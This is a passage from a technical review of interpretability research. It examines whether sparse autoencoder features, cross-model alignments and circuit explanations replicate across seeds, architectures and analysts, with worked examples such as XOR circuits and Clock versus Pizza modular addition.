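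Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, followed the process for longer in a small network trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but the similarity of features between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. A researcher who ended training when reconstruction levelled off would have wrongly concluded that the features were not reproducible.

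Scores expressed as multiples of the random level are easy to misread. Liu also reports 4.3 to 4.7 times random for Pythia-410M, a higher multiple than 2.44, but the random level is lower in that model's 1,024 dimensions. With 4,096 latents it would be about 0.11, so 4.5 times random would be a similarity of only about 0.5. Reporting both the score and its baseline is safer.

A random dictionary is also the wrong baseline for some comparisons. In one of Liu's runs, resetting inactive latents briefly raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, far above random, before it fell below that of an SAE without resets. The high agreement came from the reset. If two SAEs start from the same weights, as those of Ghosh and colleagues may have done, their similarity before training is 1, so a score above random is not evidence about what they learned.

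### Are interventions harder to pass?

Supporters of the same-predictions standard can reply that most of these results count against weak tests, not against the standard itself. Equal reconstruction error is the weakest form of predictive equivalence. An explanation score measures how well a description predicts when a latent fires, not whether the latent helps to predict what the network does. The score also depends heavily on how researchers set up the scoring, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*.

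The reply works well against the results from untrained networks. An SAE for a trained network and one for a random network describe different networks, so they could not have been predictively equivalent. Any test that used the networks' outputs would tell the two SAEs apart, because a random network cannot predict text.

Intervention tests should be harder to pass, since a description can fit the activations without predicting what happens when someone changes them. Some evidence for this comes from artificial data. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested latents whose directions matched a known feature. Up to 77 percent of them had no causal effect in a badly trained SAE, compared with 9 percent in an excellent one. Some of the latents with no effect had a cosine of almost exactly 1 with the true feature, so intervening revealed a failure that comparing directions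 had missed. In *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders*, mohamed_bal (2026) stresses that the result comes from a toy setting and is not a claim about SAEs for real language models.

The best evidence from real networks is the editing scores of the SAEs with random parts. Researchers replace some of the latent activations for one city, such as Paris, with those for another, such as Tokyo. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it leaves the other facts unchanged.

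Some of the editing scores are close to this floor. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, so its training had evidently failed. It scored 0.485 for editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained SAEs scored about 0.51. Even the trained SAEs hardly edited anything in either case, so the baselines had little to match. The scores of 0.54 to 0.58 in the data-budget study are also close to the floor, so their similarity is weak evidence of equal function.

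Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B gives a more useful comparison. In editing, the frozen decoder achieved only a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over 0.5, compared with 87 percent in one-latent probing. The frozen encoder achieved 64 percent. Editing was much harder than probing for an SAE with random directions, as the reply predicts.

The soft-frozen decoder, however, edited as well as the trained SAE. Even when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit, requiring every direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random start, the decoder scored 0.681, compared with 0.720 for full training. They argue that such directions could line up with real features only by chance, because the probability that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any starting point is practically zero.

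Latents that move only a little from their random starting directions can still represent a feature well as a group, even though no single latent does. Suppose a latent starts at a random direction w, perpendicular to a feature f, and its cosine with w must stay at or above 0.8. It can move to 0.8w + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. If ten latents do this from different random starting directions, their random parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with f. This is only one possible explanation, since Korznikov and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed how these SAEs work.

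If it is right, two soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds would be an extreme case of equal performance without shared units. Two latents that had both moved as far as allowed towards the same feature would have a cosine of 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). With the limit at 0.95, it would be about 0.1, close to the level for random dictionaries. Both SAEs could still be used to edit the same facts, because their groups of latents would point towards the same features. Comparing latents one at a time would miss this shared finding about the network.

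Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label and steer individual latents, so a feature that exists only in groups is of little use to them. They also found that trained SAEs were only 3 to 8 percent better than the best baseline when a probe could use five latents. The objection is fair for claims about a particular latent. But a claim that the layer contains an editable direction for a city's country doesn't depend on how many latents it takes to write that direction.

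Other intervention tests offer the reply less support. Chanin advises against two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, because each failed more than one of three reliability checks. Ghosh and colleagues found that targeted probe perturbation scores barely changed with the amount of training data, but a test with these problems might miss a real change. The case that interventions are harder to pass therefore rests mainly on one editing test at one layer of one model. That test detected fully random directions but not slightly adjusted ones.

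## Do findings carry over between separately trained networks?

Most of the comparisons between SAEs so far have kept the network fixed. If researchers retrain the network too, its activations can end up in a different coordinate system. Two SAEs may then disagree because the networks learned different features, because the same features point in different directions, or because SAE training varies even on the same network. A claim about language models in general needs evidence that separates these causes.

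### Neurons rarely recur

Researchers first looked for neurons that recur across networks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained image networks from different random weights and correlated their neurons' activity on the same pictures. Some neurons had a clear counterpart in another network, while others corresponded only to groups of neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model that is not a transformer. A neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other model averaged 0.291, compared with 0.078 by chance.

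Low agreement between networks does not mean that their axes are arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the axes of 12 language models are arbitrary. For each entry in one model's activation vector, they used one set of sentences to find the most correlated entry in another model's vector, then measured the pair's correlation on other sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations, which would not affect the correlations if the axes were arbitrary.

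The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell for all 12 pairs of models. Even two copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in seed reached just 0.30. A rotation chosen to maximise agreement produced more agreement than the original axes, which is why de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". When they matched the models to brain scans of people reading the sentences, the average correlation also fell, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

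The preference for particular axes may arise because some operations in a transformer act on each coordinate separately, as does Adam, the usual training algorithm. This qualifies Kornblith and colleagues' argument that little in training should favor particular axes. But the preference raises the correlation by only 0.02, so knowing what one entry responds to in one network is little help in predicting what any single entry responds to in another.

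### Latents that fire on the same words

SAE latents recur much more often than neurons. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each layer of Pythia and Mamba, then ran both models on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia latent, they found the latent in any Mamba layer whose activity correlated with it most. They made the same comparison with a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and with new SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

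| What changes | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.806 |
| Network seed and SAE | 0.725 |
| Architecture, network training and SAE | 0.681 |
| Random SAE of equal size and sparsity | below 0.2 |

Training a new SAE on the same network lowers the score from a perfect 1 by 0.194, which is more than the further drops from a new network seed (0.081) and a new architecture (0.044) combined. Each Pythia latent has about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba's 24 layers, twice as many as in a second 12-layer Pythia model, which probably raises Mamba's score slightly. For more than 60 percent of latents, the best match in Mamba had a correlation within 0.05 of that of the best match in the second Pythia model. Matching latents tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba.

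This comparison applies the same-units standard, identifying units by when they fire. It is lenient because several Pythia latents can match the same Mamba latent, and it ignores decoder directions and effects on the output. Over a quarter of Pythia's latents passed even a cutoff of 0.95.

Some of these matches may reflect the text more than the networks. Both models split text into the same tokens, so two latents that fire on the same word would correlate almost perfectly, whatever else the models had learned. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs for random networks consist mostly of latents tied to one or a few words. A random SAE is therefore too easy a baseline, and an SAE for an untrained Mamba would be better.

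### Latents in the same arrangement

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether matched latents are also arranged the same way in both networks. For example, if the latents for "king" and "queen" have similar decoder directions in one network, their counterparts should have similar directions in the other.

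1. Run both networks on the same text, between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens in the main experiments. Pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose strongest examples have no word in common, and pairs that use a latent already taken. About 20 percent of the pairs usually remain.
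3. List the decoder directions of the remaining latents in two tables, with each pair in the same row, and compare the tables using SVCCA and RSA.
4. Shuffle the pairs many times and repeat the comparison, to find out how high unrelated pairs score.

Each row in these tables is a latent, whereas the similarity measures usually compare how the networks respond to inputs. Neither measure requires the two networks to use the same coordinates.

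Between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 for the real pairs and 0.009 for shuffled ones. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Both results are far above chance. RSA, as used here, is affected by stretching and skewing, which SVCCA largely ignores, so the gap between the two scores means that the networks share linear relations among the latents much more than distances. An RSA of 0.195 is weak agreement by the same-geometry standard, and it covers only the latents that survived the second step.

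Lan and colleagues also compared small groups of related latents. For 24 latents about emotions in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Shuffled pairs score higher here than in the Gemma comparison because a small group is easier to fit by chance. For 21 latents about countries in two generations of Gemma, the score was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

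Unlike Wang and colleagues, they included a network with random weights. When they compared its SAEs with those for the trained Pythia-70M, only about 1 percent of pairs remained after the second step, compared with the usual 20 percent, and similarity was very low. However, a low score between two networks can come from poor SAEs, and they had trained these on only 100 million tokens. Other comparisons that used SAEs trained on this little data kept just 2 to 4 percent of pairs. Two such SAEs for the same trained network, from different seeds, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 in matching layers.

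### Moving an SAE to another network

A more direct test is to train an SAE on one network and use it on another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) did this with nine Pythia-70M models that differed only in their training seed. From the second layer onwards, explained variance was negative, meaning the SAE's reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation.

McCann then used Procrustes alignment to rotate the second network's activations onto the first's. The SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the rotated activations. The same thing happened in a small transformer trained to check brackets. An encoder takes dot products with fixed directions, so it will compute the wrong quantities if the whole space has been rotated, much as dictionary A's encoder would for points rotated by 60 degrees.

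McCann also trained a separate SAE on each network and compared their decoders without rotating either one. Matched directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which McCann interprets as the decoders agreeing while the encoders do not. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the networks' coordinates, which should make directions for the same feature unrelated. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the average cosine should then be about 0.18, the level for random dictionaries.

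If the SAEs started from the same weights, that would explain the high match. McCann does not report whether they did, either in the paper or in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a shorter account of the work, but the code is public, so others can check. The explanation is more plausible because McCann used only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate the SAEs, compared with the 8 billion Paulo and Belrose used for training, so the decoders may hardly have moved from their starting weights. If two decoder directions each kept a cosine of 0.96 with a shared random start and otherwise moved independently, their cosine with each other would be about 0.92 (0.96 × 0.96). Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs with decoders this close to random can still perform well.

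Other experiments confirm that a shared start can make SAEs much more stable, even on a single network. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that giving ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting directions lowered their instability score from 0.433 to 0.068 on a vision model and from 0.200 to 0.112 on Pythia-160M. Archetypal SAEs, which were designed to be stable, scored worse, at 0.243 and 0.170. Their stability seems to have come from the shared starting points rather than from the constraint that ties their directions to the data.

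An SAE's high reconstruction scores on rotated activations from another network are weaker evidence that findings carry over than they look. On the small bracket model, the SAE explained 97.6 to 99.0 percent of the variance in these activations. But when McCann fed it random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it still explained 94 to 98 percent. An SAE can apparently reconstruct almost anything with the right overall spread, so the high scores after rotation could come mostly from lining up the directions of greatest variance.

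McCann's comparison of individual latents is more informative. McCann applied one SAE to both Pythia models and checked whether each latent fired at the same places in the text. The rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer, to between 0.25 and 0.44, with 15 to 51 percent of latents exceeding 0.5. Some latents therefore carry over once the coordinates match, but many do not.

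The experiment gives good evidence that separately trained networks use different coordinates, and moderate evidence that a rotation removes part of the difference. The decoder match shouldn't count as evidence of shared features unless the SAEs started from different weights. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another network, but the reported steering experiments used unrotated vectors.

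McCann also argues that the rotation between networks is completely random. Its eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which it turns the space, are distributed like those of random rotations. But a random reordering of 512 axes would usually pass this test too, because its eigenvalues also spread almost evenly around a circle. A second check is evidence against a simple reordering, since the nearest reordering was no closer to the fitted rotation than chance would predict. Both checks are unlikely to detect a preference as slight as the one de Varda and colleagues measured, so the two papers don't necessarily conflict.

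### Testing the alignment on new inputs

An alignment map has many adjustable numbers, so it can make two networks appear to agree even when they have nothing in common. A linear map, like CCA, can fit random numbers perfectly when it is fitted on no more sentences than there are units, but the fit would fail on a new sentence.

A rotation has less freedom than a general linear map, but it can still fit noise. If two unrelated tables of random numbers each have 10,000 rows and 768 columns, the best rotation of one onto the other gives a correlation of about 0.23 on those rows and about 0 on new ones. Researchers should therefore fit the map on one set of inputs and report agreement on another, without refitting.

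The fitting and test sets also need to come from different passages, because sentences from the same passage share a topic and many words, which makes the test too easy. De Varda and colleagues avoided this in the brain comparison by keeping whole passages out of the fitting set. McCann does not describe a separate test set for the rotation. If the fit used all 65,536 tokens, chance agreement would probably be small, and the noise baseline would be the more serious problem.

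Even on new inputs, the meaning of a good score depends on the type of map.

| Map | Adjustable numbers in 768 dimensions | What agreement on new inputs supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | none, only a choice of order | the same units |
| Rotation or reflection | 294,528 | the same distances and angles |
| Any invertible linear map | 589,824 | the same information for linear readouts |
| Neural network | depends on its size | one representation can be computed from the other |

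A neural network that maps one model's activations to another's may compute the feature itself, as can happen in model stitching. Suppose the first model only records which words are in a passage, while the second has a direction for sarcasm. A powerful enough map could learn to detect sarcasm from the words and predict the second model's activations well on new passages, even though the first model does not represent sarcasm. Researchers should start with the most restrictive map that fits their claim and report how much each extra degree of freedom improves the result.

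Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared several maps between language models that had each learned a single language from separate texts, with no shared vocabulary or weights. They found that a rotation fitted on translated sentences was enough to align the models. More flexible maps, including a small neural network, had lower reconstruction error but were worse at picking out a sentence's translation from among other sentences, because they distorted the angles that this retrieval depends on.

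*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models give nearly the same dot product for every pair of inputs, some rotation or reflection brings their vectors close together. Measuring how well a rotation or reflection fits is therefore a direct test of the same-geometry standard.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the receiving model could use the information transferred by the rotation. They took the English model's activation for a question about a country's capital, rotated it and inserted it into the German model while it was answering a question about a different country. In most cases, the German model switched to the English model's answer. The effect held for five target languages and was nearly as strong as when activations were copied within a single model. One of their measures counts any rise in the probability of the inserted answer as a success, which is easier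 to achieve than a changed answer.

This result is some of the best evidence that a finding can carry over between networks. Zhou and colleagues built the map from ordinary translated sentences and tested it on a different task that depended on the model's output. The result therefore approximately meets the same-geometry standard, and it meets a version of the same-predictions standard for one kind of fact. It doesn't test the same-units standard, because they moved whole activation vectors without breaking them into latents.

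Other researchers avoid the matching problem by training one dictionary on several networks at once, as Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) do in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives each language model its own encoder and decoder, but adds the models' codes together to decide which latents fire for all of them. The method therefore forces each latent to fire on the same text in every model, so this agreement is not evidence that the models would have produced the same latents separately. A better test is whether one model's code can reconstruct another model's activations on new text. SharedSAE also trains its decoders to reconstruct across models, however, so success on this test may be partly due to the learned decoder.

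### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a much broader claim that as models grow and train on more varied tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as treating images, text and even brain activity as projections of the same underlying world. A language model and an image model should then place "dog" and "wolf" close together for the same reason, although one was trained only on text and the other only on images.

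Huh and colleagues' main test, called mutual k-nearest neighbours, uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image-caption pair, they list the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, so it would be 0.3 if three of the ten matched on average. Better language models had higher scores, which they took as a sign of convergence.

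This standard is looser than the same-geometry standard because it only compares which items are closest to each other. Two models could match on every list of closest items and still differ in how far apart the items are. The standard also doesn't compare units.

Later work has weakened the evidence for convergence. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with a million items instead of 1,024 and found that the tendency of better language models to align more closely with vision models became much weaker. A set of 1,024 items may contain only a few animals, so two models can agree on the nearest neighbors of a terrier photograph without representing breeds. When there are a million items, the ten nearest neighbors may all be terriers, and the models have to agree on finer details.

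Larger models also get higher CKA scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected for this using shuffled pairs and found that CKA no longer rose with model size, while agreement on nearest neighbours still did. It reports a similar split for video and language models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trends for SVCCA and Procrustes distance also largely disappeared. The representations of larger models seem to match better in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them. The correction removes chance agreement, but matching nearest neighbours is still easier in a small collection, so the remaining trend could weaken with more items.

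Caption wording can also distort measured alignment between language and vision models. One person may describe a clip as "a man cooking" and another as "someone chops onions in a small kitchen". A language model that is sensitive to such differences will look less aligned with a vision model that sees the same clip both times. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) uses several captions per scene to separate this noise from real disagreement. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters appeared better aligned than every language model with 7 billion parameters in the study. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia models on a collection of video clips. A ranking by raw alignment can therefore be wrong even when every model sees the same data.

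These results don't rule out shared structure. Zhou and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.78 between models of different languages when the sentences were translations of each other, and only 0.17 when they shuffled the pairs. Related languages such as English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Alignment also rose with the amount of training data, even between models of the same size, so model size alone can't explain the increase.

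Sparse features may make the shared structure easier to see. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that neighbour agreement between models was usually higher for sparse features than for the activations they came from, especially between image and language models, though it fell between some image models. An SAE can evidently discard some of what is specific to each network, even though its individual latents vary from run to run. But the measure is an average over many items, so a researcher who wants to reuse a particular latent, probe or steering vector in another network has to test that one directly.

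## Circuits and algorithms that explain the same behaviour differently

A dictionary lists a network's parts, but even a perfectly reproducible one would not explain how the network produces a behaviour. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that produce the behaviour, and an algorithm, which is the sequence of steps those components carry out. Indirect object identification is a standard test case. Given "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Anna". Two teams can agree that the model does this and still identify different circuits or algorithms, just as two SAEs can reconstruct a layer equally well with different latents.

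### Testing circuits and algorithms

A circuit is faithful if the network behaves the same way when everything outside the circuit stops contributing. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, test this by pairing each prompt with a corrupted one, for example with a third name in place of the second "Tom". They run the network on the original prompt, but every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Then

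faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's score, b is the whole network's score on the original prompts and b′ is its score on the corrupted ones. The score could be how far the network prefers "Anna" to "Tom". If b is 3.0, b′ is 0.5 and the circuit scores 2.5, its faithfulness is 0.8.

Researchers test an algorithm by checking its causal alignment with the network. They first match each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to some of the network's activations. Then they run the network on one input, replace the activations matched to a variable with their values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

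Take a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ½)

y = 3h₁ − 4h₂, where y above ½ counts as 1

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

One researcher says h₁ represents OR, because it is at least 1 whenever either bit is on, and h₂ represents AND, because it exceeds 1 only when both are on. Another says h₁ represents AND, because it reaches 2 only when both bits are on, and h₂ represents OR. In both explanations the network outputs "OR but not AND", and both fit every row of the table.

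Swapping in a value of h₁ from another input distinguishes the two accounts. When the network runs on (0, 1) but h₁ takes its value from (0, 0), the output drops from 1 to −2, which counts as 0. The account with h₁ as OR predicts this change, because OR is on for (0, 1) and off for (0, 0). The account with h₁ as AND predicts no change, because AND is off for both inputs. The OR account predicts the output correctly for all nine combinations of h₁ and h₂, so its IIA is 1.

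### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether only one explanation passes such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They also searched for neurons that matched either of two candidate algorithms.

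| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Consistent ways to label a circuit's neurons as logic gates | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Matches between neurons and an algorithm with an IIA of 1 | 159 |

Each of the two algorithms had perfect matches in more than one place. So there was no unique circuit, interpretation of the circuit, algorithm, or location for the algorithm.

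Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher because Méloux and colleagues left out the densest circuits in these runs.

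Not all of these explanations are serious rivals. If one layer passes a value on to the next, swapping that value in either layer has the same effect, but Méloux and colleagues count the two locations as incompatible explanations. The gate labels only had to be consistent with the neurons' activations, so swaps might rule out some of them, as they ruled out the account with h₁ as AND.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are many ways to compute it. When the networks had to learn several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large layers.

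Even so, two different algorithms reached an IIA of 1, the highest possible score, in the same network. A second team that reports a perfect score has therefore not shown that it found the same algorithm as the first.

### Two pathways to the same output

Redundancy is one reason several circuits can be faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B. A circuit can contain neither component, A alone, B alone, or both, and anything outside the circuit is set to 0.

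The output is A when B is set to 0, and B when A is set to 0. Either way it equals X, so both one-component circuits are perfectly faithful, as is the circuit with both components. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between {A} and {B}, because they are the same size. No other rule that treats A and B alike can decide between them either, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

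Interventions on single components do help. If someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is. The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it still predicts X, which is wrong when X is 0. The table shows how often each circuit is wrong if X is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | A set to 0 | B set to 1 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
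| {A} | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| {B} | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| {A, B} | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only {A, B} is always right. A researcher who removed one component at a time would have missed it, because removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Real language models can behave this way too. In the "hydra effect", when researchers remove a component that had seemed important, other components compensate.

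Suppose one team reports {A} and another reports {B}. The two circuits fail the same-units standard. They pass the same-predictions standard if the list of interventions contains only "change nothing", but fail it once the list includes setting A or B. Without those interventions, the accurate report is that either pathway is enough and there is no evidence for one over the other. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of circuits that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

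Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The circuit {A} is only behaviourally faithful, because it holds B at 0 while in the network B equals X. They also argue that a network has one ideal explanation. That may be true, but faithfulness on ordinary inputs is not enough to identify it.

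### When circuits overlap

Researchers used to judge automatic circuit-finding methods largely by how much their circuits overlapped with ones people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed in 2024 why this is risky. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections separately is slow, so many researchers used a fast approximation called edge attribution patching, whose circuits shared many components with those found by hand. But on a subject-verb agreement task, its circuits were completely unfaithful until they included about 1,000 connections, partly because the method underrated one essential connection near the input.

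Hanna and colleagues also tested circuits for one task on other tasks. Over all pairs of tasks, overlap in components correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), mainly because circuits that share almost no components fail on each other's tasks. Moderate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a country's capital had an overlap of 0.58, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show that the category circuit was much larger.

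Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far circuits depend on the analyst. The study kept to GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, and varied seven choices:

- how to score connections
- how to switch off the rest of the network
- how to corrupt the prompts
- how to measure success
- how strict a threshold to set
- which version of the prompts to use
- which random seed picks the prompts.

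Every option came from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations of options, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its threshold. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers dominate and how spread out the circuit is. Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, given for 41 percent of the circuits, was that early layers dominate a widely distributed circuit. The second most common, at 28 percent, was that late layers dominate a sparse one.

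The measure of success was the most influential choice, but 59 percent of pairs still disagreed when it was held fixed. The seed had little effect, but here it only determined which prompts were used, so this does not contradict the large effect of seeds on SAEs.

The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent of their connections, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a large difference in size limits how much two circuits can overlap. A 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection circuit has an overlap of 0.1 percent. Based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, about 47 percent of all pairs differ so much in size that their overlap could not exceed 4 percent, whatever connections they contained.

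When only circuits of equal size are compared, the statements disagree 27 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. For random circuits of the same sizes the figure is 42 percent, so the discovered circuits carry some information. But 27 percent is still a lot for statements that, at equal circuit size, differ almost only in which layers they name.

Mahale concludes that the different circuits are not functionally interchangeable, after comparing which prompts each pair of circuits got right. The pairs agreed on 60 percent of prompts, barely more than their accuracy alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale also discusses work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found that different circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism when only the statistics of the inputs varied.

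The conclusion is right for the collection as a whole, but many of these circuits are poor explanations. The smallest were right on about 51 percent of prompts, close to chance for a choice between two names, so there is no reason to expect two of them to agree. The largest were right on about 95 percent, so kappa between them depends on whether their few errors fall on the same prompts. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits with identical outputs, so they could not use faithfulness to choose between them. By contrast, most of Mahale's pairs already fail the same-predictions standard. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, and a planned repeat on Pythia-160M will test whether the result is specific to GPT-2.

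### Two ways to add on a clock

Two networks can also solve a task perfectly with different algorithms. Researchers have studied this mostly in small networks trained on arithmetic. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions several tasks on which networks had seemed to rediscover known algorithms. One was group arithmetic, which includes modular addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied it in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found that the algorithm depended on the network's design.

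Both main algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number is 30 degrees from the next. The Clock algorithm adds the angles, so 10 + 3 becomes 300 + 90 = 390 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network has to multiply coordinates to do this.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line, and it can do so with absolute values instead of multiplication. The scores for a possible answer c are

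Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. In the Clock algorithm, the right answer always scores 1. In the Pizza algorithm, its score depends on how far apart a and b are. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre too, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

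Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithms. In one network, attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) did not respond to the input. When they isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock. Strengthening attention moved networks from Pizza to Clock, and widening the networks moved the boundary between the two algorithms. Some networks seemed to combine the two, and only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

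A Clock network and a Pizza network that are always right pass the same-predictions standard if it compares only their answers. They fail if it compares their full sets of scores, because only the Pizza network's confidence depends on the distance between the two input numbers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are versions of the same one. The Chinese remainder theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 11. Since 59 is prime, it has no exact groupings like these, but neurons can form approximate ones. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, a group of neurons responds in a pattern that repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that is strongly active for a is also strongly active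 for a + 4 and a − 4. Together, several groups with different spacings narrow down the answer. The same pattern appears in a Clock network.

Whether the algorithm replicates therefore depends on how abstractly researchers describe it. Both networks combine approximate remainders, but only the Clock multiplies coordinates. The more abstract description is a real finding, because a network could add correctly without using approximate remainders. But more general descriptions fit more networks, and "the network computes a + b modulo 59" is true of every network that solves the task.

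### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal alignment also depends on how researchers are allowed to look for an algorithm's variables. In the XOR example, each variable was a single neuron. Usually researchers transform the activations with an alignment map, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and reverse the map. Most use a rotation, which assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions, but the definition of causal alignment doesn't require this.

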